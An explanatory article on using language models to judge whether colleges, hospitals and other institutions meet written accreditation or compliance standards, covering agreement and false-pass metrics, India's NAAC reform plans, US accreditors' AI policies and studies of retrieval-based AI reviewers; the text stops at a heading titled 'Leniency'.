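# Language models as judges of whether institutions meet written standards

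## What does it mean to judge an institution against a written standard?

Colleges, hospitals, companies and public agencies often have to meet a written standard. The assessor is the outside accreditor, auditor, inspector or regulator that decides whether they do. The assessed party is the institution under review, and a criterion is a requirement that receives its own verdict. Much of the evidence is text, and the assessed party writes most of it. Assessors therefore have a lot to read, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of that reading. An AI reviewer is a language model that judges evidence against a standard, together with its instructions and its document search. How far its verdicts can be trusted depends first on what a human assessor means by "met".

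Assessment takes several forms. Accreditation of a college, hospital or programme is an outside body's recognition that it meets that body's standards, though ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) reserves the word for the recognition of bodies that themselves carry out assessments. The same document defines an audit as gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils requirements fixed in advance. In an inspection, someone examines the thing itself, such as a lift or a kitchen, and determines whether it conforms. Regulatory conformity assessment demonstrates that a product, system or organisation fulfils legal requirements, often before it may go on the market.

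### One criterion, from wording to verdict

The Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges (ACCSC) accredits vocational schools in the United States. Its *Standards of Accreditation* (2026) require, for example, that a school have an independent and diverse advisory committee for each programme or group of related programmes. The committee must meet at least once a year, and a meeting counts only if three or more employers or practitioners from the field attend. Members must comment on the programme's objectives, length, content, equipment and facilities, and on how many students graduate and find work. The school must keep detailed minutes and show that it considered the advice.

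The school first writes a self-study, a report arguing, with evidence, that it meets an accreditor's standards. The *Self-Study Guide* from the New England Commission of Higher Education (NECHE) advises colleges to start at least eighteen months before the assessors visit and to keep the narrative to 75–100 pages. For the employer rule, the obvious evidence is a list of members and the minutes of the last meeting. ACCSC's *Program Advisory Committees* (2025), a guide for schools, recommends that a programme leader take those minutes, since a clerk with no background might miss the point of the discussion. This is sensible, but it means that an employee of the school writes the main evidence for the criterion.

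Reviewers then read the file, and in some systems this reading shapes the rest of the review. A team from ACCJC, the accreditor of California's community colleges, read a Los Angeles nursing college's self-study in October 2025, noted where the college met the standards and drew up "core inquiries". In March it made a two-day visit, which ACCJC's *Peer Review Team Report* (2026) calls a focused site visit. If a reviewer wrongly decides from the file that an institution meets a criterion, the team may therefore not ask about it on site.

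ACCSC sends a visiting team to verify what the school has submitted. The team can interview staff, students, graduates, employers and advisory committee members, and watch classes. To check the employer rule, a visitor could phone a bakery owner named in the minutes and ask whether she attended and what she said. Hospital assessors rely more on observation. Surveyors for the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, arrive unannounced and, according to its *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide*, do most of their work where patients receive care.

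At ACCSC, the commission decides the outcome, not the visitors. The visitors report each point on which they could not verify compliance, with the standard and the evidence, and may not recommend any action. The school gets at least 30 days to reply. The commission then considers the self-study, the visit report, the reply, any complaints and the school's past record. It can renew accreditation, usually for five years, defer the matter, issue a warning, impose probation, or withdraw accreditation.

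The school carries the burden of proof throughout. ACCSC acknowledges "a high level of reliance" on what schools tell it and threatens severe action against any school that knowingly misleads it. The international vocabulary also defines a decision as a conclusion that fulfilment of the requirements "has or has not been demonstrated". A finding of "not met" can therefore mean only that the school did not show that it met the standard. ACCET (2026), an accreditor of continuing education and training, used this form in an adverse decision, finding that an institution had "not adequately demonstrated compliance". Similarly, a pass means only that the evidence satisfied the assessor, and that evidence may have been thin.

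### What a verdict of "met" can cover

If the commission marks the employer rule as met, it may have established only documentary conformity, which means that the documents say what the standard requires, whether or not the practice exists. A written policy is the clearest example. Platt College's *Program Advisory Committee* policy follows ACCSC's wording very closely, including the remark that evidence of considering the committee's advice can take many forms. The policy would read the same if the committee had never met. There is no reason to think that Platt neglects its committee, and copying an accreditor's language is an efficient way to make sure that a policy leaves nothing out.

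Operational conformity means that the institution does in practice what the standard requires. For example, if a standard requires a school to consult employers about its curriculum, then employers must have reviewed the curriculum and commented on it, and the school must have considered their comments. Minutes are better evidence of this than a policy because someone has to produce them after a particular meeting, with names and a date, though they still come from the institution being assessed.

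A school's records can make it look worse or better than its practice. If a committee meets every quarter and argues for hours but its minutes run to four lines, the school meets the standard in practice but fails on paper. The opposite case is more worrying for students, and ACCSC (2026) dealt with something close to it in May when it voted to continue the probation of Hamrick School, which trains truck drivers in Ohio. ACCSC had asked for proof that instructors had at least three years of practical experience in what they taught. The school sent a new policy for verifying employment, a blank verification form and a list of its six instructors, but no evidence that it had verified anyone's experience. A reviewer who checked only whether a verification policy existed would have passed the school.

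The Hamrick file also contained two employment rates for the same programme, 88% in the school's annual report and 64% in its later reply. The figures may describe different groups of graduates. A careful reader can find the conflict but can't tell from the file how many drivers got jobs. ACCSC formally found the school's management non-compliant, partly because the self-study left out information in more than 23 required areas. The accreditor treated sloppy paperwork as a sign of a poorly run school, which is reasonable as long as tidy paperwork takes some competence to produce.

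Whether a practice achieves its purpose is a separate question from whether it exists. A school could meet every formal element of the rule for ten years without its committee doing any good. ACCSC distinguishes a committee that contributes to a school's success from one that "simply meets and reviews topics". In its guide, ACCSC suggests asking whether the school changed anything because of the committee's recommendations, and what happened as a result.

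Accreditors have moved towards asking about results. The ATS Commission on Accrediting's *Self-Study Handbook* (2026), written for North American theological schools, traces the change. The commission's first standards, in the 1930s, dealt with resources such as libraries and qualified teachers. In the 1970s it began to ask whether those resources suited the school's own goals, and in the 1990s it required schools to show how far they were achieving those goals. Accreditors now care most about results, which are the hardest thing to establish from a policy document. An AI reviewer that works only from the submitted file can check the school's written policies directly, but it has to infer practice and results from whatever evidence the school chose to include. Some checks therefore have to happen outside the documents.

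### Checklists, rubrics and vague words

Parts of the employer rule suit a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Did the committee meet in the past year? Did three employers or practitioners attend? Do the minutes include the date, time and place? Two readers with the same minutes should give the same answers, and if they differ, one has probably made a mistake.

A rubric is a scoring guide that describes what each level of performance on a criterion looks like. For the employer rule, the lowest level might describe a committee that exists only on paper, the middle one a committee that meets and comments, and the top one a committee whose comments the school can connect to changes in its courses. A rubric records more than a checklist does, but the difficulty becomes choosing between adjacent levels. The Distance Education Accrediting Commission (DEAC) uses a graded scale with the same general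 definitions for every standard. Its visiting evaluators report whether an institution meets, partially meets or does not meet each one, according to DEAC's *Business Evaluator Report Template* (2025). In a form for subject specialists, DEAC (2025) defines "partially meets" as compliance with some but not all elements of a standard, and "does not meet" as a failure to show compliance with a majority of them. An institution that satisfies two elements out of five fits both definitions. Evaluators presumably settle such cases by habit or discussion, which the form does not record.

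Vague wording leaves still more room for judgment. ACCSC want committee members who can give a "meaningful review", and counting the attendees doesn't settle whether a review was meaningful. The Joint Commission's standards describe what must be "substantially in place" in a hospital. The vagueness is often deliberate. NECHE call their standards "almost entirely qualitative" and defend this as a way to judge very different colleges in light of their own missions. The ATS Commission on Accrediting leave some terms, such as "formation" and "diversity", undefined on purpose because member schools understand them differently. There is a good case for this, because a precise rule can fit many of the institutions under it badly and is easier to satisfy on paper. A school that needs three names on an attendance sheet can get them without holding a meaningful review.

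When a criterion is vague, two competent assessors can apply it to the same file and reach different verdicts without either making an error. ISO/IEC accept this in their definition of inspection, which allows for "professional judgement" where requirements are general. Anyone who compares an AI reviewer with a human one therefore needs to know how often two humans would agree.

### Measuring agreement

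The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of criteria on which two assessors give the same verdict. If a human and an AI reviewer each judge 100 criteria and give the same verdict on 90, percent agreement is 90%.

Some of that agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

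Chance agreement is the rate at which two assessors would agree if each kept their overall share of passes but assigned them at random. With two possible verdicts, it is the product of the assessors' shares of "met" plus the product of their shares of "not met". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. On graded scales, weighted kappa treats "meets" against "partially meets" as a smaller disagreement than "meets" against "does not meet".

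Neither figure separates harsh errors from lenient ones. A false pass is a verdict of "met" on a criterion that is not met, and the false-pass rate is the share of unmet criteria that a reviewer passes. False passes are often the errors that matter most to an accreditor, because a school will object to a wrong "not met" but not to a wrong "met".

The following invented cases each involve 100 criteria, and take the human's verdicts as correct.

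| Case | Both "met" | Both "not met" | Split | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fails 50 criteria, 45 of them the same | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 10% |
| Each fails 5, none the same | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 100% |
| Each fails 5, three the same | 93 | 3 | 4 | 96% | 90.5% | 0.58 | 40% |
| Human fails 5, AI reviewer passes everything | 95 | 0 | 5 | 95% | 95% | 0 | 100% |

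The AI reviewers in the top two rows both agree with the human 90% of the time, but the first finds 45 of the 50 failures, while the second finds none of the five and wrongly fails five criteria that were met. In the second row, the agreement comes entirely from both assessors passing nearly everything. Two assessors who each passed 95% of criteria at random would agree slightly more often, 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905). In the last row, a program that prints "met" for every criterion without opening a file agrees with the human 95% of the time.

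Established colleges presumably meet most accreditation criteria, so a study that reports high agreement on accreditation should also report how many criteria were unmet. Kappa helps, but it becomes unstable when few criteria are unmet. The AI reviewer correctly identifies three more unmet criteria in the third row than in the second, and kappa rises from −0.05 to 0.58. A study with five unmet criteria cannot distinguish a useful reviewer from a useless one with any confidence, however many met criteria it adds.

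The false-pass rate can also mislead, because calculating it requires knowing which criteria are truly unmet, and researchers usually have only the human panel's verdict to go by. For example, if the minutes describe a meeting with the bakery owner that never happened, a panel that relies on them without calling the owner will wrongly pass the employer rule. An AI reviewer that makes the same mistake will then be scored as correct.

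## Who uses language models for this, and what do the rules allow?

News that an accreditor "uses AI" can mean very different things. It may only have announced a plan. It may be running a pilot, in which an AI reviewer's verdicts have no effect on the institution. It may have given its staff a tool that searches or summarises documents while people still decide. Or it may let a program decide whether an institution meets a criterion. Trials in Ontario that compared language models with human reviewers of colleges were pilots, and the auditors there still work without AI. The published plans and policies of India's national accreditor, three American accreditors and England's care regulator contain no clear case of a language model reaching verdicts by itself.

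### India's plan to accredit colleges without visiting them

The National Assessment and Accreditation Council (NAAC) accredits India's universities and colleges, and for most of its history it has given them letter grades, with A++ at the top. Its chairman, Anil Sahasrabudhe, told NDTV that about 70% of the assessment was based on documents and 30% on a visit by a team of academics.

In February 2025, federal investigators arrested ten people, including members of a NAAC inspection team, for seeking bribes from a private university in Andhra Pradesh in exchange for higher grades, as Chettri reported in *Two-member teams, 5-minute notice, no gifts* (2025). A petition to India's Supreme Court listed cash, gold, mobile phones and laptops among the alleged bribes, according to a Times of India article that the blog krishjayaprakash (2025) reposted. NAAC barred the university from accreditation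 for five years and the seven members of the visiting team for life. It also removed about 900 assessors, nearly a fifth of its pool, some for dishonesty, some because it had too little information about them, and others because it thought they wrote poor reports.

NAAC then moved its visits to colleges online. Two assessors would conduct each visit, the college would receive the meeting link five minutes before the start, and staff would show the campus on live video with location tracking on. Assessors still visited universities in person, but the universities could not give them bouquets or shawls.

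In July, NAAC announced a larger change, according to The Free Press Journal's *New NAAC Accreditation System To Focus On AI-Driven Assessment & Online Verification* (2025). Starting in August, it would replace physical inspections with "AI-driven assessment" and online document checks. Basic accreditation would have two outcomes, accredited or not accredited. Institutions could also apply for one of five graded levels, and NAAC would visit only those at levels 3, 4 and 5.

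For the basic verdict, NAAC would score universities on 55 parameters, with a pass mark of 50%, and affiliated colleges on 40 parameters, with a pass mark of 40%. This is much looser than requiring institutions to meet every criterion. If the parameters carry equal weight, an affiliated college could pass with full marks on 16 of them and zero on the other 24.

AI has a limited role in this "AI-driven assessment". After an institution submits its documents, software generates questions about them and sends these to around 100 people whom NAAC picks at random. Sahasrabudhe said the reviewers include retired vice-chancellors, faculty members, industry leaders, administrators and people from charities. Every institution starts with a credibility score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rises when reviewers confirm that the documents are authentic, and falls when they find discrepancies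 or false data. AI also tracks the reviewers' credibility.

Language models are well suited to writing questions about a file, but in this design people answer them. The announcement did not specify who or what awards the marks on each parameter, or how the credibility score affects those marks. Sahasrabudhe described another use to Tiwari (2025) in an interview for *NAAC grades to be replaced by binary system*. Indian institutions now send overlapping data to many agencies. Under a scheme called One Nation One Data, they would submit it once a year to a single portal, where AI tools still in development would flag suspicious entries. Such flags can direct an official to entries that need checking, but they do not determine the verdict.

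The stakeholder check is the most original part of the plan, and its value depends on whom NAAC asks. Suppose a college submits minutes of a meeting with local employers. An employer named in them could say whether the meeting took place, but a retired vice-chancellor in another state could say only whether the minutes look normal, which is a test of documentary conformity. Random selection makes bribery harder, since a college can't easily pay 100 strangers, but they are also unlikely to have seen the college. Tracking the reviewers could make this worse, because if the software scores them by how often they agree with each other, it will give a lower score to a reviewer who disagrees with the rest because she knows the meeting never happened.

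NAAC can also catch false claims through complaints, because institutions must post their data on their own websites, where students and staff can see it. Sahasrabudhe told Tiwari that "we operate on trust" and that NAAC need not verify every institution's data individually, but that penalties for deliberate falsehood would be strict. An institution could lose its accreditation for up to five years. Relying on complaints may work well for claims that students can check themselves, such as the number of books in the library, but probably less well for the minutes of a committee that few students have heard of.

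Dropping visits would also remove a check that NAAC already had. In April 2025 Sahasrabudhe told the Times of India that NAAC compared the score from an institution's data with the score from the visit, and that if the two differed by more than 30%, one of them had to be wrong. The institutions affected would mostly be newcomers, because only about 40% of universities and 18% of colleges had accreditation and NAAC wanted more than 90% of institutions to have it within five years. Visits would return at the higher levels, for institutions that are presumably better run. This is a sensible way to cover many colleges quickly, but it puts the visits where false documents are probably least common.

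### What NAAC had launched by 2026

NAAC repeatedly postponed the launch of its new system. Telangana Today reported the first timetable, under which basic accreditation would begin within four months and the graded levels by December 2024. On 30 May 2024 NAAC withdrew institutions' application form, according to *Is there a functional national assessment and accreditation council?*, an opinion article in The Hans India that called the council "almost dysfunctional". That August, NAAC (2024) told institutions that had asked to switch to the new system to wait for the details. After the arrests, it promised a launch in April or May 2025, as Careers360 reported in *NAAC to roll out binary accreditation system from April-May 2025*, and then promised a launch in August.

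In September NAAC was still calling the framework "proposed". In a public notice, *Basic (Binary) Accreditation Framework (BAF) & Maturity Based Graded Levels (MBGL) Accreditation* (2025), NAAC warned colleges about self-declared experts who were already running seminars on the new method, and threatened legal action against anyone who used its manuals without permission.

On 5 December 2025, NAAC wrote in its *Public Notice* (2025) that basic accreditation was "to be launched soon". Three days later Sukanta Majumdar, a junior education minister, confirmed in a written answer to parliament that the reform would come in two phases. The answer, the Ministry of Education's *New Framework of National Assessment and Accreditation Council* (2025), gave no date and did not mention AI. Later that month Careers360 reported that NAAC had "recently launched" the framework. Careers360 probably misread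 the December notice, since its article also repeated the notice's rules for institutions waiting for the launch.

News from 2026 also suggests that nothing had started. GKToday's *NAAC Accreditation Halt Raises Concerns in Higher Education* reported that no university or college had received fresh accreditation in the current academic year. Vajiram & Ravi, which like GKToday prepares people for civil-service exams, attributed the story to a New Indian Express article of 1 April 2026. webindia123's *Time-bound recognition and accreditation reforms in Higher education* (2026) reported a minister's reply on 5 August to a parliamentary question about accreditation reform. The reply covered several new online portals and a bill, still before a parliamentary committee, that would base all regulation of higher education on public self-disclosure. As reported, the reply did not mention basic accreditation.

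NAAC's AI-supported system therefore seems to have remained a plan until at least August 2026, and there are no results from which to estimate how many false passes it would produce. Meanwhile, NAAC has extended grades that would otherwise have expired, some of which presumably came from assessors it has since removed.

### What American accreditors allow

Three American accreditors have written rules on AI in their reviews. The Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges (SACSCOC) endorsed its guideline, *Artificial Intelligence in Accreditation*, in December 2024. The other two texts are ACCET's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2025) and NECHE's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Accreditation Process*. NECHE may not have adopted its statement. The file name marks it as proposed, and the text ends with the word "DATE" where the adoption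 date would normally go.

| | SACSCOC | NECHE (proposed) | ACCET |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in preparing a self-study | Allowed. The institution attests that the report is true | Allowed. The institution discloses and describes the use in its introduction | No specific rule. The institution needs internal AI policies and must document its oversight on request |
| AI in the hands of reviewers | No AI tools that would expose the files to outsiders, and no AI agents in deliberations | Allowed as support for peer judgment, not as a replacement | Allowed for analysis. Qualified people must validate the output and make the final decision |
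| Confidentiality | Institutions should use only private platforms that do not train on their data. Staff may not use external tools until SACSCOC has a secure one | Only systems that the commission licenses | Users must comply with the data protection and confidentiality rules that apply |

All three let colleges use AI, but they differ in how they hold the college responsible. SACSCOC makes the institution answer for every statement, even those drafted by software, and warns that models can invent citations, people and places. NECHE wants readers to know that AI was involved. Disclosure helps a reviewer less than attestation does, because a general remark in the introduction doesn't show which sentences staff have checked. Such a remark may also stop being useful once nearly every college includes one.

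SACSCOC also raises an objection about the purpose of a self-study, which is supposed to make people from different parts of a college sit down and discuss how well it is doing. If a model compiles the narrative, the college may get a better report but learn less from producing it.

SACSCOC has the strictest rules for reviewers. Its evaluators may not upload a college's files to an AI tool that would give unauthorised people access to them, and its committees should not let an AI assistant summarise their meetings. The first rule, read literally, might permit a model that runs entirely on a reviewer's own computer. But SACSCOC also warns that reviewers' use of AI could damage the quality of the review, so it would probably not welcome this.

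ACCET, by contrast, has the most permissive rules. It lets AI-generated analyses, reports and even recommendations inform accreditation decisions once qualified staff or evaluators have reviewed and validated them. The guidelines don't define validation. Evaluators who read only the AI's summary can't notice what it left out, but they save no time if they have to reread the whole file. ACCET sensibly promises to review its AI policies periodically for accuracy, but it sets no measure such as a false-pass rate.

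It is therefore hard to separate tools that help an assessor read from tools that reach a verdict. Where the first reading of the self-study shapes the site visit, as at ACCJC, an AI summary could in effect decide whether a college meets a criterion. If the summary described an advisory committee as active but omitted that no employer had attended since 2023, the college might pass because of the summary, even though everyone had followed every rule about human decisions.

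The policies mostly cover what people may do and contain little evidence of what they are doing. NECHE, however, says it maintains a secure AI system for its own staff, to support them and make their work more efficient.

### England's care regulator

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and adult social care in England, and inspects and rates hospitals, care homes and other providers. A regulator like this could use AI to estimate which providers are most at risk of giving poor care, and to read unstructured text such as patients' comments. Either use could change which providers get inspected without changing how inspectors rate them. For example, a care home that the software wrongly ranked as low-risk might wait longer for an inspection.

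CQC has published little about using AI in these ways. Its main statement on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (updated May 2026), is almost entirely about providers' use of AI. CQC plans to consider what that use means for how it registers, assesses and rates providers, and says that having or lacking AI does not predict a particular rating. The statement does not describe any tool that reads providers' evidence for inspectors, but this may change because CQC is developing new assessment frameworks and digital systems.

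CQC is concerned about documents written with AI, and warns that inappropriate use of AI, "for example when applying for CQC registration", can lead to wrong decisions. A new care home has no patients to observe and no record of care, so CQC has to rely more on its application than on the paperwork of a home that has been open for years. A fluent application that describes procedures nobody has set up is especially dangerous at that stage.

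### Why adopt AI reviewers, and why assessors object

The best argument for AI reviewers is workload. India wants to raise the share of colleges with accreditation from 18% to more than 90%, which means accrediting at least five times as many. Yet NAAC has removed about 900 assessors, and in April 2025 a committee suggested removing another 1,200. Together, that would be more than a third of the pool. Even a full team can see only part of a large institution. In July 2025, the medical university KGMU in Lucknow was preparing for a three-day NAAC inspection of a campus with 77 departments and 149 buildings. Visiting every department would have meant seeing about 26 a day. The departments were also rehearsing their presentations, so part of what the visitors saw would have been staged.

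AI may also give reviewers more to read. A college that can use it to draft a narrative in an afternoon has less reason to be brief, and under SACSCOC's rules reviewers must read the narrative largely without AI. A page limit such as NECHE's is a simple way to limit the narrative's length, although it does less to limit the evidence that a college attaches.

Some of the burden of accreditation falls on the institutions, and AI reviewers would not remove it. EducationWorld's *Parliamentary panel flags gaps in NAAC accreditation process* reports that an Indian parliamentary committee called accreditation "long, bureaucratic and cumbersome" and pointed to the time institutions spend on annual reports and site visits. A single data portal would help with the reports even if no language model read them. Much of the money that NAAC's plan would save is the cost of sending people to colleges, which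 an accreditor can stop doing without AI.

Supporters also expect more consistent verdicts, which NAAC has reason to want. When it re-examined institutions in early 2025, about half kept the same grade, and some of the others dropped by one or two grades. NAAC had picked cases that looked suspicious, so the results don't give a general error rate, but they do show that a college's grade could depend heavily on who assessed it. Using the same AI reviewer for every college would remove differences between visiting teams, but if the reviewer tended to miss a certain kind of problem, it would do so at every college.

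An AI-based system without visits would prevent colleges from bribing assessors with gold coins or laptops in person, but officials would still run the system, choose its settings and decide which results to reopen. The Supreme Court petition raised concerns about officials as well as visiting teams. It mentioned an investigation of NAAC officials, and complained that NAAC had reopened the checking of several institutions' data and lowered their scores without hearing them. An institution assessed by an AI-based system would need to know why it lost marks and have a chance to reply, as schools do at ACCSC.

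Assessors' objections about confidentiality are serious but probably temporary. Self-studies can contain financial details, strategic plans and student data, none of which belong in a public chatbot. An accreditor can address most of these concerns by licensing a private system, as NECHE has done for its staff. SACSCOC's ban on employees using external tools lasts only until it can provide a secure one.

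The objection about judgment would apply even to a perfectly secure system. SACSCOC and NECHE both defend peer review because it relies on the reviewers' expertise, and SACSCOC adds that a model's biases may distort how it reads passages about race or gender. Peers who have run a college may well notice that a plan is unrealistic when a model would only detect that the plan exists. Neither accreditor offers evidence on how often peers notice such problems, or how often two peer teams would reach the same verdict from the same file. Without such figures, the appeal to expertise is a reasonable presumption, and it is weakest for simple criteria, such as whether the minutes have a date, where expertise adds very little.

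## How does a language model turn documents into a verdict, and where do errors enter?

An AI review usually has six steps. Someone splits the standard into criteria. Software reads in the documents and cuts them into passages, then searches for the passages relevant to each criterion. The model receives a prompt containing the criterion and those passages, and returns a verdict with reasons. A program or a person then combines the verdicts into a report. An early mistake usually carries through to the report, because the model can't consider evidence, such as meeting minutes, that the search missed.

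Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, tested such a system on written security policies. Their criteria were the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard. Controls are measures such as masking personal data or recovering equipment from staff who leave. Certified auditors supplied three real sets of policy documents, along with their own verdicts on whether the documents alone met each criterion. The auditors judged that one set met 21 of the criteria, another 55 and the third all 93. Eight small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then judged the same policies.

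Balanced accuracy, one of the main measures, is the average of the share of met criteria that a reviewer passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. A program that passed everything would agree with the auditors on 61% of these verdicts, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the average of 100% and 0%. The best model, the larger of two versions of IBM's Granite 4.1, had a balanced accuracy of 75.0% and a kappa of 0.528.

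Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error a model tends to make, but combining it with the kappa and the auditors' totals does. The last two columns below are estimates calculated from these figures, assuming that the scores pool all three sets of policies.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Met criteria passed | Unmet criteria passed (false-pass rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1, larger version | 75.0% | 0.528 | about 92% | about 42% |
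| Granite 4.1, smaller version | 73.4% | 0.458 | about 74% | about 27% |
| Phi-4 | 59.9% | 0.163 | about 20% | close to 0% |
| Mistral | 54.6% | 0.109 | about 99% | about 90% |

The best-scoring model wrongly passed about two in five of the criteria that the policies did not meet. The smaller Granite model scored slightly worse overall but made far fewer false passes. An accreditor that worries most about false passes might reasonably prefer it, even though it wrongly fails about a quarter of the criteria that are met. Phi-4 and Mistral both did poorly, Phi-4 because it failed nearly every criterion and Mistral because it passed nearly every one.

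All eight models ran on an ordinary desktop computer, without the graphics processor that larger models need. Negi and colleagues chose them for small organisations that can't afford better hardware or don't want to send their policies to an outside company. The scores therefore don't show what leading models can do.

Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, tested stronger models on a similar task. They took 1,007 controls from NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue, and asked whether the policies of two organisations covered each one fully, partly or not at all. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the experts' verdicts on 90.7% of controls at one organisation and 84.9% at the other. Four small models that ran locally matched between 35% and 71%. Before the two human experts discussed their disagreements, their agreement with each other had kappas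 of 0.76 and 0.71, so some of the remaining errors are probably matters of opinion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

### Splitting the standard

ISO/IEC 27002 is already divided into controls, but many standards put several requirements in one sentence or paragraph. ACCSC's employer rule, for example, covers the committee's membership and meetings, its comments on the programme and the school's response. If a model is asked about all of these at once, it may pass a school that meets only most of them. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), psychologists and a language model scored the same 1,080 rubric items from 0 to 2. Their scores matched 91.8% of the time, and in the most common disagreement the model gave a 2 where the psychologists gave a 1.

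Language models seem to give more consistent verdicts when the questions are narrower. The rubrics in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of programming skill, consist of small, self-contained items. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 510 of these items five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them.

An accreditor can also hand some of the pieces to ordinary code. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system for reviewing confidentiality agreements that turns a company's written guidance into rules a computer can execute, short questions for a language model, and tests for each rule. For the employer rule, the model would extract the names and jobs of the people at the meeting, and the code would check that at least three of them were employers or practitioners. The code would always count correctly, but the result would still depend on the model extracting the right names and jobs.

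This remedy takes staff time, because someone has to write the rules and revise them whenever the standard changes. It also suits only some criteria. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) asked a model to match 75 rubric items with four simple checking programs. The items were for judging summaries, medical advice and conversations, and the model found no match for any of them.

Splitting a rule also means deciding in advance questions such as whether an employer who joins by phone counts as attending. A visiting team can decide when the case comes up, but a program needs the answer before the first review, and a bad answer will cause the same error at every college.

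### Finding the evidence

Negi and colleagues cut the policies into passages of 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words. Each passage overlapped with the next by 50 tokens, which made a cut less likely to separate a sentence from its context. An embedding model turned each passage and each criterion into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning, and the software picked the passages whose numbers were closest to the criterion's. A reranker, a slower model that processes the criterion and a passage together, could then score how relevant each passage was. In the full procedure, the first search kept 15 passages, and the language model judged each criterion from the best five, about two pages of text.

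They combined two embedding models and two rerankers in twelve ways. The larger Granite agreed with the auditors on 80.6% of verdicts when one embedding model searched first and a reranker chose among the results. With the other embedding model and no reranker, agreement fell to 75.6%. The difference is about five verdicts in a report on 93 criteria, which seems to justify a little extra computing time. The choice of language model mattered more, since Mistral averaged only 65.6% agreement.

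Search made a much larger difference in Saha and Shukla's study. When they gave the model an organisation's whole policy collection, about 80,000 words, without any search, its accuracy was 54.6% at one organisation and 51.8% at the other. Always answering "not covered" would have scored 47% and 44%. Keyword search raised accuracy to 60.5% and 56.9%. Search by meaning did better still, at 70.2% and 68.7%, probably because organisations rarely use the standard's own vocabulary. Newer models handle long documents better, so these gaps may have narrowed, but a large college can submit far more than 80,000 words.

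Even a good search can return too little evidence for a verdict. Human reviewers checked the passages for 200 controls at each organisation and found that the top passage was enough to support a verdict in only about two thirds of cases. The evidence for the employer rule, for example, might be spread across several places, with the date of a meeting in the minutes, the members' employers in an appendix, and the school's response in the next year's plan.

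Searching by similarity probably also favours the institution. It finds passages that resemble the criterion, and a policy that repeats the accreditor's wording resembles it most. Evidence against the school may read differently, or may consist of two conflicting figures, such as Hamrick School's employment rates. A search might easily return only one of them, and the school would then wrongly pass.

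### From passages to a verdict

A passage can be relevant without being sufficient. For example, a policy may require regular reviews of who has access to a computer system without naming anyone to carry them out. Saha and Shukla's system first rates how fully the passages cover a control, then identifies what is missing and how to fix it in a separate step. When the system did everything in a single step, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 70.2% at the first organisation and from 84.9% to 68.7% at the second. The full procedure took about 15 seconds and cost about eight cents per control, or $84.60 for all 1,007, far less than an expert's time would cost. The strongest models' remaining errors mostly involved the "partly covered" category, and the experts had also disagreed most about whether coverage was full or partial.

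Models can also mistake the requirement for evidence that the institution meets it. The prompts in *ReCon* included both the requirement and the policy passages, and many of the models treated the requirement as part of the policy. Gemma 3n, for instance, attributed data masking to a policy when it appeared only in the requirement. A model that makes this error could pass any institution on any criterion. A simple safeguard would be to make the model quote its evidence and have a program check that the quotation appears in the institution's documents.

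Some of the small models also failed to follow instructions. Llama 3.2 repeated the question when the prompt was loose. With a stricter prompt, it structured its answer properly but left out the required evidence.

Asking a model how confident it is offers little protection against wrong verdicts. In the examples Negi and colleagues examined, confidence was 90 or 95 for every pass and 30 for every fail. If an accreditor had people check only the low-confidence verdicts, with scores like these they would check all the fails and none of the passes, so they would never see a false pass. Gemma 3 gave 65 both when it was right and when it was wrong.

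### When the model's assumptions replace the rule or the evidence

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about security, education and regulation, and it may use patterns from that text to fill gaps in a file. If a college describes its quality assurance as "robust", the model may infer that somebody reviews the courses every year, because most colleges with quality assurance do that. The verdict would then describe a typical college rather than the one under review.

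Negi and colleagues deliberately relied on such knowledge. Many organisations don't have the full ISO standard, which costs money, so the models had to recall the guidance behind each requirement. Recalling the guidance did not guarantee applying it well. Phi-4 had recalled more of it than any other model in an earlier test, at 83%, but its balanced accuracy was only 59.9%.

Removing the rule from the prompt tests whether a model uses it. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five open-weight models almost 4,000 cases about regulations and platform policies, then deleted the rule and asked again. Only 5.3% of the verdicts changed. Substituting a rule from an unrelated field changed 8.2%, and turning "must" into "must not" changed 7.0%. The four general-purpose models gave the right verdict in 90–92% of cases with the rule, and their accuracy stayed within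 four percentage points of that without it.

These results are not as bad as they look. Many of the cases probably described conduct so plainly wrong that nobody would need the rule to judge it. The prompts also cut each rule off after 300 characters, so the important part was sometimes missing. In the few cases where a model got the verdict right with the rule and wrong without it, swapping in another rule changed the verdict 73–100% of the time, so the models could evidently use a rule when they needed one.

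The danger for accreditation is greatest where a standard differs from common practice. A model that relies on its general idea of a good advisory committee might pass one where two employers attended, although ACCSC requires three. A test set of ordinary colleges would not reveal this error, because the model would usually reach the right verdict anyway.

Sadhu and colleagues had the models quote the most relevant part of the rule before giving a verdict. This did not significantly improve any of the five models, and it made one of them 2.8 points less accurate on the cases it was meant to help. Deleting or swapping the rule is more useful as a test. It requires one extra run and no human verdicts, and it shows an accreditor which verdicts would have been the same under any rule, though not whether those verdicts are wrong.

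### Leniency

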